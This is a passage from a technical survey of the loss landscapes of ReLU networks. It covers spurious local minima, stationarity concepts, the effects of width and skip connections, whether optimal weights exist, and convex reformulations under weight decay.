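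Liu illustrates the possible shapes of these minima with a single neuron σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), whose output weight is fixed at 1. The data points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with target 1, so the cells are the four quadrants of the (w₁, w₂)-plane. In the quadrant where both weights are positive, the only minimum is (1, 1), with loss 0. In the quadrant where w₁ > 0 and w₂ < 0, the minima form the half-line w₁ = 1, with loss 1/2. In the quadrant where both weights are negative, the loss is 1 everywhere.

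A cell can also have no local minimum in its interior. This happens when all solutions of the convex problem correspond to weights outside the cell. The loss then decreases towards some part of the boundary. Liu's theorem does not rule out local minima on the boundary.

### Hinge loss: flat or sharp minima

For some losses, all the interesting minima lie on boundaries. The hinge loss, used for classification with labels y = 1 and y = −1, equals σ(1 − y·f(x)) at a data point x. It is zero when f(x) has the correct sign and an absolute value of at least 1.

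*The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2018) treats this last σ as another neuron, so that the cells also record which data points have positive loss. In each of these smaller cells, the loss is a polynomial in which no parameter is squared. Its second derivative with respect to each parameter is therefore zero, so it is harmonic, and a harmonic function has no local minimum inside a region unless it is constant there. Every local minimum is therefore either flat (in a cell of constant loss or on the edge of one) or sharp (on a boundary away from such cells).

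This holds for any depth and for fully connected and convolutional networks. It also holds for leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small positive constant instead of replacing them with zero.

The network vσ(wx) shows both kinds. With one data point x = 1 and label 1, the loss for w > 0 is σ(1 − vw). This loss is zero, and so flat, wherever vw ≥ 1. With three data points at x = 1, two with label 1 and one with label −1, the average loss for w > 0 is (3 − vw)/3 when vw is between −1 and 1, and (1 + vw)/3 when vw is above 1. The minima lie along the curve vw = 1, at the bottom of a V-shaped valley, where the loss is 2/3.

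Laurent and von Brecht proved that sharp minima have positive loss, so if a network can reach zero loss, all its sharp minima are spurious. They also proved that flat minima have zero loss, but only for fully connected networks with leaky ReLUs and generic data. With ordinary ReLUs, even the network vσ(wx) has flat minima with positive loss, because its loss is constantly 1 for w < 0.

Two results hold for networks with one hidden layer when a hyperplane can separate the two classes. With ReLU, at every local minimum, a data point with positive loss activates no neuron that has a nonzero output weight. With leaky ReLU and equally weighted classes, every local minimum is global. The ReLU result does not extend to the usual hinge loss for three or more classes.

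### Weight decay makes cells convex near a good fit

Weight decay adds (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Milne (2018), in *Piecewise Strong Convexity of Neural Networks*, showed that this penalised loss is strongly convex within each cell wherever the network fits the data well enough. Strong convexity means that the second derivative in every direction is at least some constant c > 0.

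He considered bias-free networks with a single output, a ReLU on that output as well, and at least two neurons in each of the k hidden layers. Let ℓ be half the average squared error, r a bound on the length of the inputs, and M the largest factor by which any of the weight matrices can stretch a vector. The result holds on the set where

√ℓ · Mᵏ⁻¹ < (λ − c)/(√2 · k(k + 1)r).

On this set, every critical point inside a cell is a local minimum, and all local minima are isolated, including those on boundaries.

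We can see why in the network vσ(wx) with the data point (1, 1), although it is narrower than Milne's theorem allows. For w > 0, ℓ is ½(vw − 1)². Its second derivative in the direction (a, b) is

(wa + vb)² + 2(vw − 1)ab,

which is at least −|vw − 1|(a² + b²). Any negative curvature is thus limited by the error vw − 1. The penalty adds λ(a² + b²), so the sum is positive wherever |vw − 1| < λ. For λ between 0 and 1, the penalty leaves a single minimum of the former curve vw = 1 in this half-plane, at v = w = √(1 − λ). There the error is exactly λ in size, so this minimum falls just outside the region that the estimate covers.

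Milne's set contains all the global minima if λ is large enough, but a large penalty can also push all the weights to zero. In his first experiment, Milne trained a network with two hidden neurons to fit x/4 at 100 points between −1 and 1, with λ = 0.4. On average, 87% of the fall in the penalised loss came after training entered the set. However, such a network can reduce ℓ by at most 1/8 of the sum of its squared weights, and the penalty is 1/5 of that sum, so the penalised loss is lowest when all the weights are zero.

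Milne examined the penalised loss of larger networks along the paths taken by stochastic gradient descent on three image classification problems. The loss was almost always piecewise strongly convex along these paths, but this does not show how it curves in other directions.

### Stationary points on the boundaries

At a crease the loss has no gradient, so we need another definition of a stationary point. Tian and So (2023) compare several in *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks*. A point is Clarke stationary if some weighted average of the limiting gradients from the surrounding cells, with nonnegative weights, is zero. It is Fréchet stationary if the loss does not decrease at a positive rate in any direction. Every local minimum is Fréchet stationary, and every Fréchet stationary point is Clarke stationary.

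The two-neuron example shows that all three notions differ. The valley meets the boundary of its cell at the points with w₂ = 0, w₁ > 0 and v₁w₁ = 1. From the side w₂ > 0, the limiting gradient at these points is zero, so they are all Clarke stationary. From the side w₂ < 0, the limiting gradient has entry v₂ for w₂ and zeros elsewhere.

| Sign of v₂ | Clarke stationary | Fréchet stationary | Local minimum |
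|---|---|---|---|
| v₂ > 0 | yes | no | no |
| v₂ = 0 | yes | yes | no |
| v₂ < 0 | yes | yes | yes |

If v₂ > 0, lowering w₂ reduces the loss, which is the exit from the valley described earlier. If v₂ = 0, reducing the loss requires changing v₂ and w₂ together, and the loss falls only at second order. These differences matter because, as Tian and So report, the known guarantee for the stochastic subgradient method (a version of stochastic gradient descent for functions with creases) is only that it converges to a Clarke stationary point.

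The usual chain rule can also give wrong answers at a crease. For example, σ(t) − σ(−t) equals t, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but a program that takes the slope of σ at zero to be 0 computes a slope of 0 at t = 0. Tian and So give an easily checked condition that is necessary and sufficient for the chain rule to hold for a network with one hidden layer.

Testing whether a point is a local minimum can require checking many cells, because up to 2ᴹ cells can meet at that point if M data points lie exactly on the switching boundaries of neurons. *Efficiently testing local optimality and escaping saddles for ReLU networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) gives an algorithm that avoids checking them all for networks with one hidden layer. It solves one convex quadratic problem for each hidden neuron and then one or a few nonconvex ones. The algorithm was efficient in most of their experiments,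 but it requires a point exactly on the boundary, and training almost never reaches such a point. Tian and So developed a test that also works close to one.

Tian and So proved that testing Fréchet stationarity is co-NP-hard for general piecewise linear functions, meaning it is at least as hard as confirming that a logical formula has no solution. A later paper, *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions* (2025), left open whether the problem becomes easier when the number of variables is fixed.

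For a function of d variables in max-min form whose description has length s, testing stationarity at a point by checking the surrounding cells one by one takes time s^(O(d)). This is polynomial for each fixed d, but the exponent grows with d. Ye (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses*, showed that no algorithm can make the exponent grow more slowly than d, assuming that a similar limit holds for finding k mutually connected vertices (a k-clique) in a graph.

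The proof turns a graph into the loss of a small convolutional network with 2k trainable parameters, grouped into pairs z₁, …, z_k. Each pair selects a point of the graph. The network computes penalties P_u(zᵢ), which are zero if zᵢ selects the point u. For every point c, some choice of zᵢ selects c and makes the penalties of all other points at least 1. The loss is the maximum of

−P_u(zᵢ) − P_v(zⱼ)

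over all i < j and all forbidden pairs (u, v), meaning pairs that are not joined in the graph or that repeat the same point. If the graph has no k-clique, any selection of k points includes a forbidden pair. The term for that pair is 0, so the loss is 0 everywhere. If there is a k-clique, we can select its points, and every term becomes negative. Scaling these parameters down brings them as close to the origin as we like while the loss stays negative. The origin is therefore a local minimum exactly when the graph has no k-clique.

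In 2026 an OpenAI algorithm refuted the exponential time hypothesis, on which many lower bounds of this kind depended. Ye's weaker assumption about cliques has not been refuted. The hard examples use max-pooling, which takes maxima inside the network, and a loss that is piecewise linear in the trained weights, so they do not show that the test of Yun and colleagues must be slow for an ordinary network with one hidden layer.

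## Are there bad local minima, and does extra width remove them?

If we remove the ReLUs from a network, its squared loss has no spurious local minima under mild conditions on the layer widths. With the ReLUs, spurious local minima exist for nearly every data set, at any depth and width. Extra neurons often make training much less likely to end in one, but some of these minima remain however many neurons we add.

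### Linear networks

A linear network is a ReLU network with every σ left out, so it computes Wₖ₊₁⋯W₂W₁x. It can represent only linear functions, yet its loss is not convex in the weights. For f(x) = vwx and the single data point (1, 1), the loss is (vw − 1)², as it was for vσ(wx) with w > 0. The gradient is zero only at the global minima, which form the curve vw = 1, and at the origin, where the loss is 1. The origin is not a local minimum, because setting v = w = t for a small nonzero t lowers the loss to (1 − t²)².

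Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks*, proved that this picture is general. They assume that every hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output, and that the loss is a differentiable function of the product matrix Wₖ₊₁⋯W₁ whose critical points are all global minima. The squared loss qualifies because it is convex in the product. Every critical point in the weights is then either a global minimum or a saddle point, which has points of lower loss arbitrarily close by. We can tell them apart by computing the gradient with respect to the product, which is zero at the global minima and nonzero at the saddles.

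### A local minimum at the best straight line

On a finite data set, a ReLU network can behave like a linear one if all its neurons are on at every data point. Yun and colleagues used this to construct spurious local minima.

Take the data points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). The function σ(x − 1) passes through all three, so the lowest possible loss is 0. The best straight line is x/2 − 1/6, with an average squared error of 1/18. A network with two hidden neurons can compute this line as

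σ(x/2 + 5/6) + 0 · σ(1) − 1.

The first neuron receives 5/6, 4/3 and 11/6 at the three data points, and the second, whose input weight is 0, always receives 1. These numbers are all positive, so small changes to the parameters leave both neurons on at every data point. The three outputs still lie on a straight line, and no line has a lower loss than 1/18. The network is therefore at a spurious local minimum. Rescaling the first neuron gives infinitely many more such minima.

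For other data sets, the proof also has to show that some point in parameter space has a lower loss. Let ȳ be the best affine fit. We sort the data points by their fitted values and cut the list at a gap between two of them. Let β be the middle of the gap and γ a small positive or negative number. At the data points, the network

β + σ(ȳ − β + γ) − σ(β − ȳ + γ)

equals ȳ − γ below the cut and ȳ + γ above it. If the errors below the cut do not add up to zero, one sign of γ reduces the loss. In the example, a cut between the first two points with γ = −1/9 lowers the loss from about 0.056 to 0.043. If the errors add up to zero at every possible cut, a more delicate perturbation is necessary.

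The theorem requires a single output, distinct data points, at least two hidden neurons, and data that no affine function fits exactly. It also holds for leaky ReLUs whose two slopes are almost equal, such as 1 and 1.001. For smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, Yun and colleagues give a three-point data set on which a network with two hidden neurons can reach loss 0 but also has a local minimum at the best linear fit.

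### Any depth, any piecewise linear activation

He, Wang and Tao (2020), in *Piecewise Linear Activations Substantially Shape the Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks*, extended the construction to any depth, any number of outputs and any piecewise linear activation function that is not linear. Such a network has infinitely many spurious local minima under these assumptions:

- no linear model fits the training data exactly;
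- all data points are distinct;
- every hidden layer is wider than the output layer;
- the activation function has a breakpoint where the slopes on the two sides do not add up to zero;
- the loss is continuously differentiable, and its derivative is zero only where the prediction equals the label.

The condition on slopes excludes only functions such as a|x|. He et al. can drop this condition if the first hidden layer has at least two more neurons than the output layer and every later hidden layer has at least one more than the output layer. The squared loss and the cross-entropy loss, which is standard in classification, satisfy the condition on the loss, but the hinge loss does not.

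To go from one hidden layer to several, we add large biases. If h is a number that one layer produces at a data point, then σ(h + c) − c = h for every large enough c, so a further layer can pass h on unchanged. Both the local minimum and the better point therefore carry over to deeper networks. If the activation function has several breakpoints, one of its linear parts may cover only a short interval. The construction then shrinks and shifts the hidden values until they all fit into that interval.

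The loss at these minima is no lower than that of the best linear model. Once a training run's loss falls below that level, the run cannot end at one of them unless the loss rises again. It could still end at another kind of spurious minimum.

### Valleys with an exit

The minima in this construction all lie in one cell, and paths of constant loss connect them into a valley. He et al. state that, for one hidden layer and a strictly convex loss, all local minima in a cell form a single valley.

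This statement fails for two neurons with biases but no output bias when both are on at the data points (0, −1) and (1, 1). To fit the data, one neuron needs a positive output weight and the other a negative one. Exchanging the two neurons gives another set of minima in the same cell. No path of minima inside the cell joins the two sets, because one output weight would have to pass through zero. The other neuron would then have to fit both points alone, which is impossible because its contribution has the same sign wherever it is on.

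We can often leave such a valley without raising the loss, as in the example with two data points in the previous section. With the three data points above, the second neuron has output weight 0, so we can change it from σ(1) to σ(x − 1) without affecting the function. Raising its output weight then increases the output at x = 2, where the line is too low, so the loss falls.

Yun and colleagues cite a theorem by Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna that such exits always exist in networks with one hidden layer and at least as many neurons as data points. These networks have no strict spurious minima, where the loss is lower than at every other nearby point, but they can still have flat ones. At every width, the parameters for which all neurons are on at all data points fill a region of positive volume. If no affine function fits the data, every local minimum in that region is spurious.

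### Full rank in most cells

Even so, most cells of a wide enough network contain no spurious minima. The proof by Karhadkar and colleagues uses the Jacobian J, the same kind of derivative matrix we used for the functional dimension. It has one row per data point and one column per parameter. Let e be the list of errors at the m data points. The gradient of the squared loss is a multiple of Jᵀe, so Jᵀe = 0 at every critical point where the loss is differentiable. If J has rank m there, then e = 0 and the loss is 0.

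If all neurons are on at all data points, the entries in each column of J are the values of an affine function at the data points, so with n inputs the rank is at most n + 1, whatever the width. The rank can be higher in cells where the neurons have more varied patterns. For a bias-free network with one hidden layer, the derivatives at the data point xⱼ with respect to the input weights of neuron i are vᵢaᵢⱼxⱼ, where vᵢ is the neuron's output weight and aᵢⱼ is 1 if the neuron is on at xⱼ and 0 if it is off. For generic data and nonzero output weights, only the activation pattern affects the rank of these columns. Most patterns give full rank because a large random matrix of zeros and ones is almost always invertible.

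The resulting theorem concerns a layer of N neurons with

N ≥ m/n and N ≥ C log(m/(εn)) for some constant C.

In all but a fraction ε of the cells, every differentiable critical point with nonzero output weights is then a global minimum. For 60,000 data points with 784 inputs each, m/n is only about 77.

However, this count includes the patterns that no weights can produce, and nearly all patterns are of this kind when there are many more data points than input dimensions. If there are at least as many input dimensions as data points, and the data are in general position, every pattern is possible. But a linear function can then fit any labels, so the best linear fit is no longer a spurious minimum.

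The result for networks with one input and biases is more informative, as it counts only cells that exist. To get full rank, it is enough for the neurons to include m suitable patterns between them, out of the 2m that a single neuron can have. This is like collecting a complete set of coupons by drawing them at random, and

N ≥ 2m log(m/ε)

neurons are enough for all but a fraction ε of the cells. For 100 data points and ε = 1%, this is about 1,840 neurons. The same width also rules out spurious minima on the boundaries of most cells. If there are at least 2m log(2m/ε) neurons with positive output weights and as many with negative ones, most cells also contain global minima.

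For deeper networks, Karhadkar and colleagues' theorem requires the last hidden layer to be slightly wider than the number of data points, while the widths of the other layers only have to grow logarithmically. Its count again includes activation patterns that cannot occur.

### From cells to training runs

Training could have a large chance of ending in a bad cell even if only a small share of cells are bad, because cells differ in size and training moves from cell to cell. Many good cells may contain no minimum, and training would only pass through those.

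Karhadkar and colleagues deal with the differences in size by estimating volumes. For Gaussian random weights and one hidden layer without biases, J has full rank with probability at least 1 − ε if

N ≥ (8/γ²) log(n/ε) + (2/γ)(m/n + 1).

The number γ measures how well random neurons separate the data points. If two points are at an angle φ from each other, seen from the origin, a random neuron separates them with probability φ/π, and γ is at most φ/π. For 1,000 points with 100 inputs, γ = 0.1 and ε = 1%, the bound is about 7,600 neurons.

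They drew 100 random networks for each combination of width, input dimension and data set size, and computed the rank of J. With the input dimension fixed, the width needed for full rank grew in proportion to the number of data points, and it grew more slowly when the input dimension was higher. When the input dimension grew in proportion to the number of data points, the necessary width stayed constant. These experiments test networks at initialization, and J may lose rank during training.

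Gradient descent can end at a spurious minimum even in very small problems. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) gives an example with one neuron and two data points whose input vectors form an obtuse angle. The neuron is initially inactive at the first point, which has a positive target, and active at the second, so only the second point affects the gradient. Under a condition on the inputs, the neuron never becomes active at the first point, so its output there stays at zero and never fits the target.

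*When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves that gradient descent on both layers of a network with two hidden neurons can learn a linear function from finitely many Gaussian inputs. But with only two neurons and Gaussian initial weights, a constant probability of failure is unavoidable.

### Teachers and students

*Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of spurious minima on finite data. In the first, some neurons are either off at every data point or on at every data point, as in the construction with the best linear fit. In the second, every neuron switches somewhere within the data, but the neurons are still in the wrong positions.

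We can study the second kind on its own with the population loss, which averages over the entire input distribution. If the inputs are Gaussian, a neuron with no bias is on for exactly half of the distribution unless its input weights are all zero. In a teacher-student problem, we train one network, the student, to match the targets generated by a fixed network, the teacher. If the student is at least as wide as the teacher, the lowest possible loss is 0.

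Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied the simplest version, in which both networks are sums of neurons with output weight 1. The teacher has k neurons whose input weights v₁, …, vₖ are perpendicular and have length 1. The population loss is

½ · average of (σ(w₁·x) + ⋯ − σ(v₁·x) − ⋯ − σ(vₖ·x))².

It has an exact formula, because the average of σ(w·x)σ(v·x) is ‖w‖‖v‖(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/(2π), where θ is the angle between w and v.

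Luo, Wu and Lee (2018) proved in *No spurious local minima in a two hidden unit Relu network* that every local minimum is global when the network has two hidden neurons. Yun and colleagues point out that the proof assumes weights of length 1, and that the result fails for finite data and weights of other lengths.

Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each pair of widths up to 20. The table shows how often it converged to a spurious local minimum.

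| Teacher neurons | Student of the same width | One extra neuron | Two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0% |
| 18 | 90.0% | 36.9% | 0% |

For 20 teacher neurons and 20 student neurons, the rate was 94%.

A run that appears to have stopped might only be moving very slowly, so they used a computer to prove that there was a minimum nearby. Let p be the final point, ε a bound on the length of the gradient at p, λ the smallest curvature of the loss there in any direction, and B a bound on the third derivatives nearby. At a distance t from p, the loss is at least

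F(p) − εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6.

If ε is small enough, this is larger than F(p) for some t. Every point on the sphere of radius t around p then has a higher loss than p, so there is a local minimum inside the sphere. The program evaluated all the bounds without rounding errors and checked that the minimum has positive loss. For six neurons, the minimum lies within about 10⁻⁷ of the computed point.

At this minimum, five student neurons lie close to five teacher neurons. The sixth points away from the remaining teacher neuron, and the other five compensate by leaning slightly towards it. The loss is about 0.025, compared with about 1.0 for a constant output equal to the teacher's average. For 20 neurons, the two losses are 0.033 and 3.4, so although gradient descent nearly always failed to find the teacher, it still matched it closely.

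### One or two extra neurons

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli explained the pattern behind these minima in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (April 2026). The loss depends only on the inner products among the student's and teacher's weight vectors, so the conditions for a critical point reduce to equations in these products. The equations do not depend on the number of inputs.

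Their solutions fall into families according to how many student neurons are anti-aligned, meaning they point away from their teacher neurons. The other neurons compensate, as in the six-neuron example, which keeps the anti-aligned ones from turning around. Each family has its own loss value, so the final losses of many training runs cluster around a few levels.

For a teacher with 17 neurons, the table gives the share of 10,000 randomly initialized runs that ended in each family. The rows do not cover every run.

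| Anti-aligned neurons | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.1% | 59.3% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 9.0% | 0% |

With one extra neuron, the family with a single anti-aligned neuron disappears. Huang and colleagues cite Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, who proved that an extra neuron can turn a minimum into a saddle by adding a direction in which the loss falls. But families with two or more anti-aligned neurons can still occur. These are new arrangements that involve the extra neuron, not old minima with an inactive neuron added.

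The benefit of the second extra neuron is less certain than it appears from the table. In the same paper's comparison of training methods, plain gradient descent reached the global minimum in 64% of runs with one extra neuron and 77.5% with two. When the output weights were trained too, the shares were 68% and 99.5%. With no extra neurons, about 13% of runs succeeded whether or not the output weights were trained, so fixing those weights is not what causes the spurious minima.

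### Minima that survive any width

Adding neurons does not always remove the remaining minima, although the experiments might suggest that a few more would. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues proved this in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* (October 2026). They give a teacher with two inputs and three neurons, all with output weight 1, whose input weights have length 1 and point at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. For every student with three or more neurons, the population loss under Gaussian inputs has a spurious local minimum. The student's output weights are all positive there, but the point is a local minimum among all nearby weights, so the result does not require training to keep them positive.

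With three student neurons, the minimum is strict. For wider students, we can split one of these neurons into several copies that point in the same direction, and divide its output weight among them. The function stays the same, but the copies can now move separately. If two equal copies turn by a small angle in opposite directions, their effects on the function cancel to first order, so the loss changes only to second order. For the right choice of neuron, this change is positive, so moving the copies apart does not lower the loss.

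Zimmermann and colleagues show that, with two inputs and positive output weights, the student neurons at any critical point have at most twice as many different directions as there are teacher neurons. For example, if the teacher has three neurons, even a student with 1,000 neurons has at most six directions at a critical point, so the extra neurons only duplicate the directions of others.

An extra neuron with output weight 0 would be more useful. Its input weights can be rotated to any direction without changing the function, and changing its output weight can then reduce an error in that direction. With three or more inputs, every local minimum with such a neuron has loss 0.

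### What a skip connection changes

A linear skip connection adds a term b·x, with trainable weights b, to the output. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that it removes the bad local minima that extra width cannot remove. They assume that the teacher has positive output weights, that its neurons' directions lie in a plane, and that the student is at least as wide as the teacher. Under these assumptions, every local minimum at which the student's output weights are nonnegative has loss 0.

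To see why the skip helps, write σ(z) = |z|/2 + z/2. A network without biases is then a sum of absolute values plus a linear function. For Gaussian inputs, these two parts are uncorrelated, so the loss splits into a loss for the absolute values and

⅛ · ‖(s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + ⋯) − (t₁v₁ + t₂v₂ + ⋯)‖².

Here sᵢ and wᵢ are the student's output weights and directions, and tᵢ and vᵢ are the teacher's. Without a skip, turning a neuron to fit the absolute values better may make this second term worse. With a skip, b can cancel the linear error for any position of the neurons, so only the loss for the absolute values matters.

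The absolute value |w·x| is the same for w and −w, so each neuron corresponds to a line through the origin of the plane. At a spurious minimum, the student's lines and the teacher's lines would have to alternate around the origin. This is impossible if the student has more neurons than the teacher. If they have the same number, the loss at such a point curves downwards in some direction, so the point is not a minimum.

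Generative AI helped substantially in finding these proofs, and Lean verified them. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the teacher's directions need not lie in a plane. Their theorem leaves open whether spurious minima exist where some of the student's output weights are negative.

For finite data, they prove a weaker version about points that have the lowest loss within a ball of some fixed radius around them. If the inputs resemble a Gaussian distribution closely enough for that radius, every such point with nonnegative output weights has loss 0. The theorem does not exclude spurious local minima that are lowest only in a much smaller ball. In networks with biases, adding a skip connection does not remove all spurious local minima. We can make every neuron's bias negative enough that the neuron is off at all the data points, and let the skip connection and the output bias compute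 the best affine fit. Small parameter changes leave the neurons off, so this is again a spurious local minimum whenever the network can fit the data better than an affine function.

### Comparing the settings

| Result | Loss | Output weights | Effect of extra width |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | finite data | free | spurious minima remain |
| Karhadkar and colleagues | finite data | nonzero | the share of bad cells shrinks |
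| Safran and Shamir | Gaussian population | all equal to 1 | fewer runs end at spurious minima |
| Huang and colleagues | Gaussian population | all equal to 1, or trained | some families disappear, others become rare |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Gaussian population | positive at the minimum | some spurious minima remain |

The existence and training results are compatible because a minimum can exist at every width even if few or no training runs end there. The example of the teacher with three neurons shows that width cannot guarantee a surface without spurious minima, but the theorem doesn't give the probability that gradient descent ends at one. The success rates with one or two extra neurons come from experiments with perpendicular teacher neurons and at most 20 student neurons. These rates fell as the teacher grew, so a fixed number of extra neurons may not be enough for larger teachers.

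Zimmermann and colleagues cite a proof by Du and colleagues that, for much wider networks, gradient descent from a random start converges to a global minimum under suitable assumptions. Karhadkar and colleagues note that when the width is on the order of the square of the number of data points, training is "lazy", meaning the weights barely move from their starting values. The spurious minima with every neuron on at every data point still exist in such a network, but a typical random start is far from them.

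## Does a best set of weights exist, and how hard is it to find?

For finitely many data points and the squared loss, a network with one hidden layer and one output always has a best set of weights. With two outputs, or with a target that covers a whole region of input space, a best set may not exist, because the loss can keep approaching its infimum as the weights grow without limit. Finding the best weights is NP-hard in general. For a fixed input dimension, it takes polynomial time if the network is wide enough and the loss includes weight decay.

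### Weights that grow forever

Suppose the target on the interval from −1 to 1 is a step, equal to 0 for x < 0 and 1 for x > 0. The network

c(σ(x) − σ(x − 1/c)), with c ≥ 1,

rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1/c and agrees with the target everywhere else. Its squared error is the integral of (1 − cx)² over this short stretch, which is 1/(3c). A larger c always gives a smaller error, but no continuous function has error 0. The infimum is therefore 0, and no weights attain it.

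Dereich and Kassing proved that, under mild assumptions, this cannot happen when the target is continuous and the network has one hidden layer and one output. Lindsey (2026) gave an explicit example in *The Geometry of Limits in ReLU Network Function Spaces* showing that it can happen with two hidden layers.

A set of functions is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. The functions that a fixed architecture can compute may not form a closed set. If a limit lies outside the set, functions in the set can approximate it with errors that tend to 0 but never equal 0, so it has no best approximation in the set.

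The answer depends on how we measure distance. On every bounded interval, σ(x + c) − c tends to x as c grows, although a single neuron cannot compute x on the whole line. Lindsey measures the distance between f and g by the largest value of |f(x) − g(x)|/(1 + ‖x‖) over the whole input space. By this measure, σ(x + c) − c does not converge to x, because at x = −2c the two differ by c, and c/(1 + 2c) tends to 1/2. She proved that the set of functions computed by networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and a single output is closed under this measure. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender had already proved this for the largest difference on a bounded cube, and had conjectured that it also holds for deeper networks.

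The counterexample has two inputs, three neurons in the first hidden layer and two in the second. The first layer computes u₁ = σ(x₁), u₂ = σ(x₂) and u₃ = σ(x₁ + x₂). The network is

f_M = σ(Mg + h₁) − σ(Mg + h₂),

with g = u₁ + u₂ − u₃, h₁ = −4u₁ + u₂ + 2u₃ and h₂ = −2u₁ + 4u₂. The function g is zero where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and positive where their signs differ. Where g is positive, a large M turns both neurons on, the terms Mg cancel, and h₁ − h₂ remains. Where g is zero, M has no effect and each neuron keeps its own bend. At (1, 1), for example, f_M is σ(1) − σ(2) = −1 for every M.

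As M grows, f_M converges to a CPWL function with eight linear pieces. Lindsey proved that no network with these widths computes this limit, so the limit has no best approximation by such networks. The same failure occurs on every closed and bounded set with a nonempty interior. By the two-layer theorem, a wider network with two hidden layers can compute the limit.

In both examples, two neurons become more alike as their output weights magnify the shrinking difference between them. In the first example, the neurons are σ(x) and σ(x − 1/c). In the second, they are the second-layer neurons, which we can rescale to σ(g + h₁/M) and σ(g + h₂/M), with output weights M and −M. Lindsey proved that in single-output networks, every limit outside the set involves output weights that diverge in this way. She chose the architecture and explained the mechanism to Claude Opus 5.5, which found the counterexample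 after more than an hour of searching.

At any single input, f_M equals its limit once M is large enough. A best set of weights therefore exists for any finite data set taken from the limit function, because some f_M fits it exactly.

### Trying every activation pattern

For one hidden layer and one output, Arora and colleagues gave an algorithm that finds the best weights for any finite data set. It first absorbs the size of each output weight into the neuron's input weights and bias, so that every output weight is +1 or −1. It then goes through every combination of output signs and activation patterns over the data. For each combination, the outputs at the data points are affine in the remaining parameters and the activation pattern is a set of linear inequalities, so minimising the loss under these inequalities is a convex problem. The best of these solutions is the global minimum.

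This also shows that the squared loss has a minimum, because a convex quadratic function that is never negative attains its minimum on any polyhedron, and there are only finitely many polyhedra to compare. Other losses may not have a minimum. For example, with the cross-entropy loss log(1 + e⁻ᶠ) and a single data point, the loss falls towards 0 as the output f grows, but never reaches it.

With m data points, n inputs and N neurons, the running time is at most on the order of 2ᴺmⁿᴺ times a polynomial. This is polynomial in m if n and N are fixed, but the exponent is large. For 100 points in general position in the plane, each neuron has 9,902 possible patterns, so five neurons require solving about 3 × 10²¹ convex problems.

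A network with two outputs may have no best weights, even for a finite data set. Take one with two inputs, two hidden neurons and no output biases. Let the data points be the three corners of a triangle, with targets (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). For a small ε > 0, let the hidden neurons have outgoing weights (1, ε) and (−1, ε).

| Data point | First neuron | Second neuron | Output | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
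| first corner | 1 | 0 | (1, ε) | (1, 0) |
| second corner | 0 | 1 | (−1, ε) | (−1, 0) |
| third corner | 1/(2ε) | 1/(2ε) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

An affine function can take any three values at the corners of a triangle, so neurons with these values exist. The loss is 2ε²/3, which we can make as small as we like. No choice of weights makes the loss 0, because a neuron's value is never negative, so producing both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) would require outgoing weights that point in opposite directions. Every output would then lie on the horizontal axis, so the network could not also produce (0, 1).

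Weight decay on all the parameters guarantees that a minimum exists for any architecture. The penalty grows without bound as the weights grow, so only a bounded region of parameter space can contain the best ones, and a continuous loss always has a minimum on a closed and bounded region.

### Turning weight decay into a convex problem

Weight decay also lets us replace the search over patterns with a single convex problem. Pilanci and Ergen (2020) found this reformulation for networks with one hidden layer in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*. They prove it by convex duality, but we can also derive it directly.

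Let the network be f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x) + ⋯ + v_Nσ(w_N·x). To include biases, we append a coordinate 1 to every input. The aim is to minimise

½[(f(x₁) − y₁)² + ⋯ + (f(xₘ) − yₘ)²] + (λ/2)[‖w₁‖² + v₁² + ⋯ + ‖w_N‖² + v_N²].

We first choose the scale for each neuron that minimizes its penalty. Rescaling does not change the product |v|‖w‖, and ‖w‖² + v² is at least 2|v|‖w‖, with equality when |v| = ‖w‖. The neuron's smallest penalty is therefore λ|v|‖w‖.

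Let r = |v|w. The neuron then contributes σ(r·x) or −σ(r·x) to the output, depending on the sign of v, and adds λ‖r‖ to the objective. Because this group penalty is proportional to the length of each vector r, rather than to the length squared, it tends to make some of the vectors exactly zero.

We can group the neurons by activation pattern, the set of data points where a neuron is on. Let S₁, …, S_P be the possible patterns. A neuron with pattern Sᵢ must satisfy r·xₖ ≥ 0 for k in Sᵢ and r·xₖ ≤ 0 for all other k. These inequalities define a cone Kᵢ on which the neuron's outputs at the data points are linear in r.

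If two neurons have the same pattern and the same output sign, we can add their vectors. The sum stays in the cone, the outputs add up correctly, and the penalty does not increase, because ‖r + r′‖ ≤ ‖r‖ + ‖r′‖. One positive neuron pᵢ and one negative neuron qᵢ for each pattern are therefore enough. The problem becomes to minimise

½ · sum over k of (Fₖ − yₖ)² + λ · sum over i of (‖pᵢ‖ + ‖qᵢ‖),

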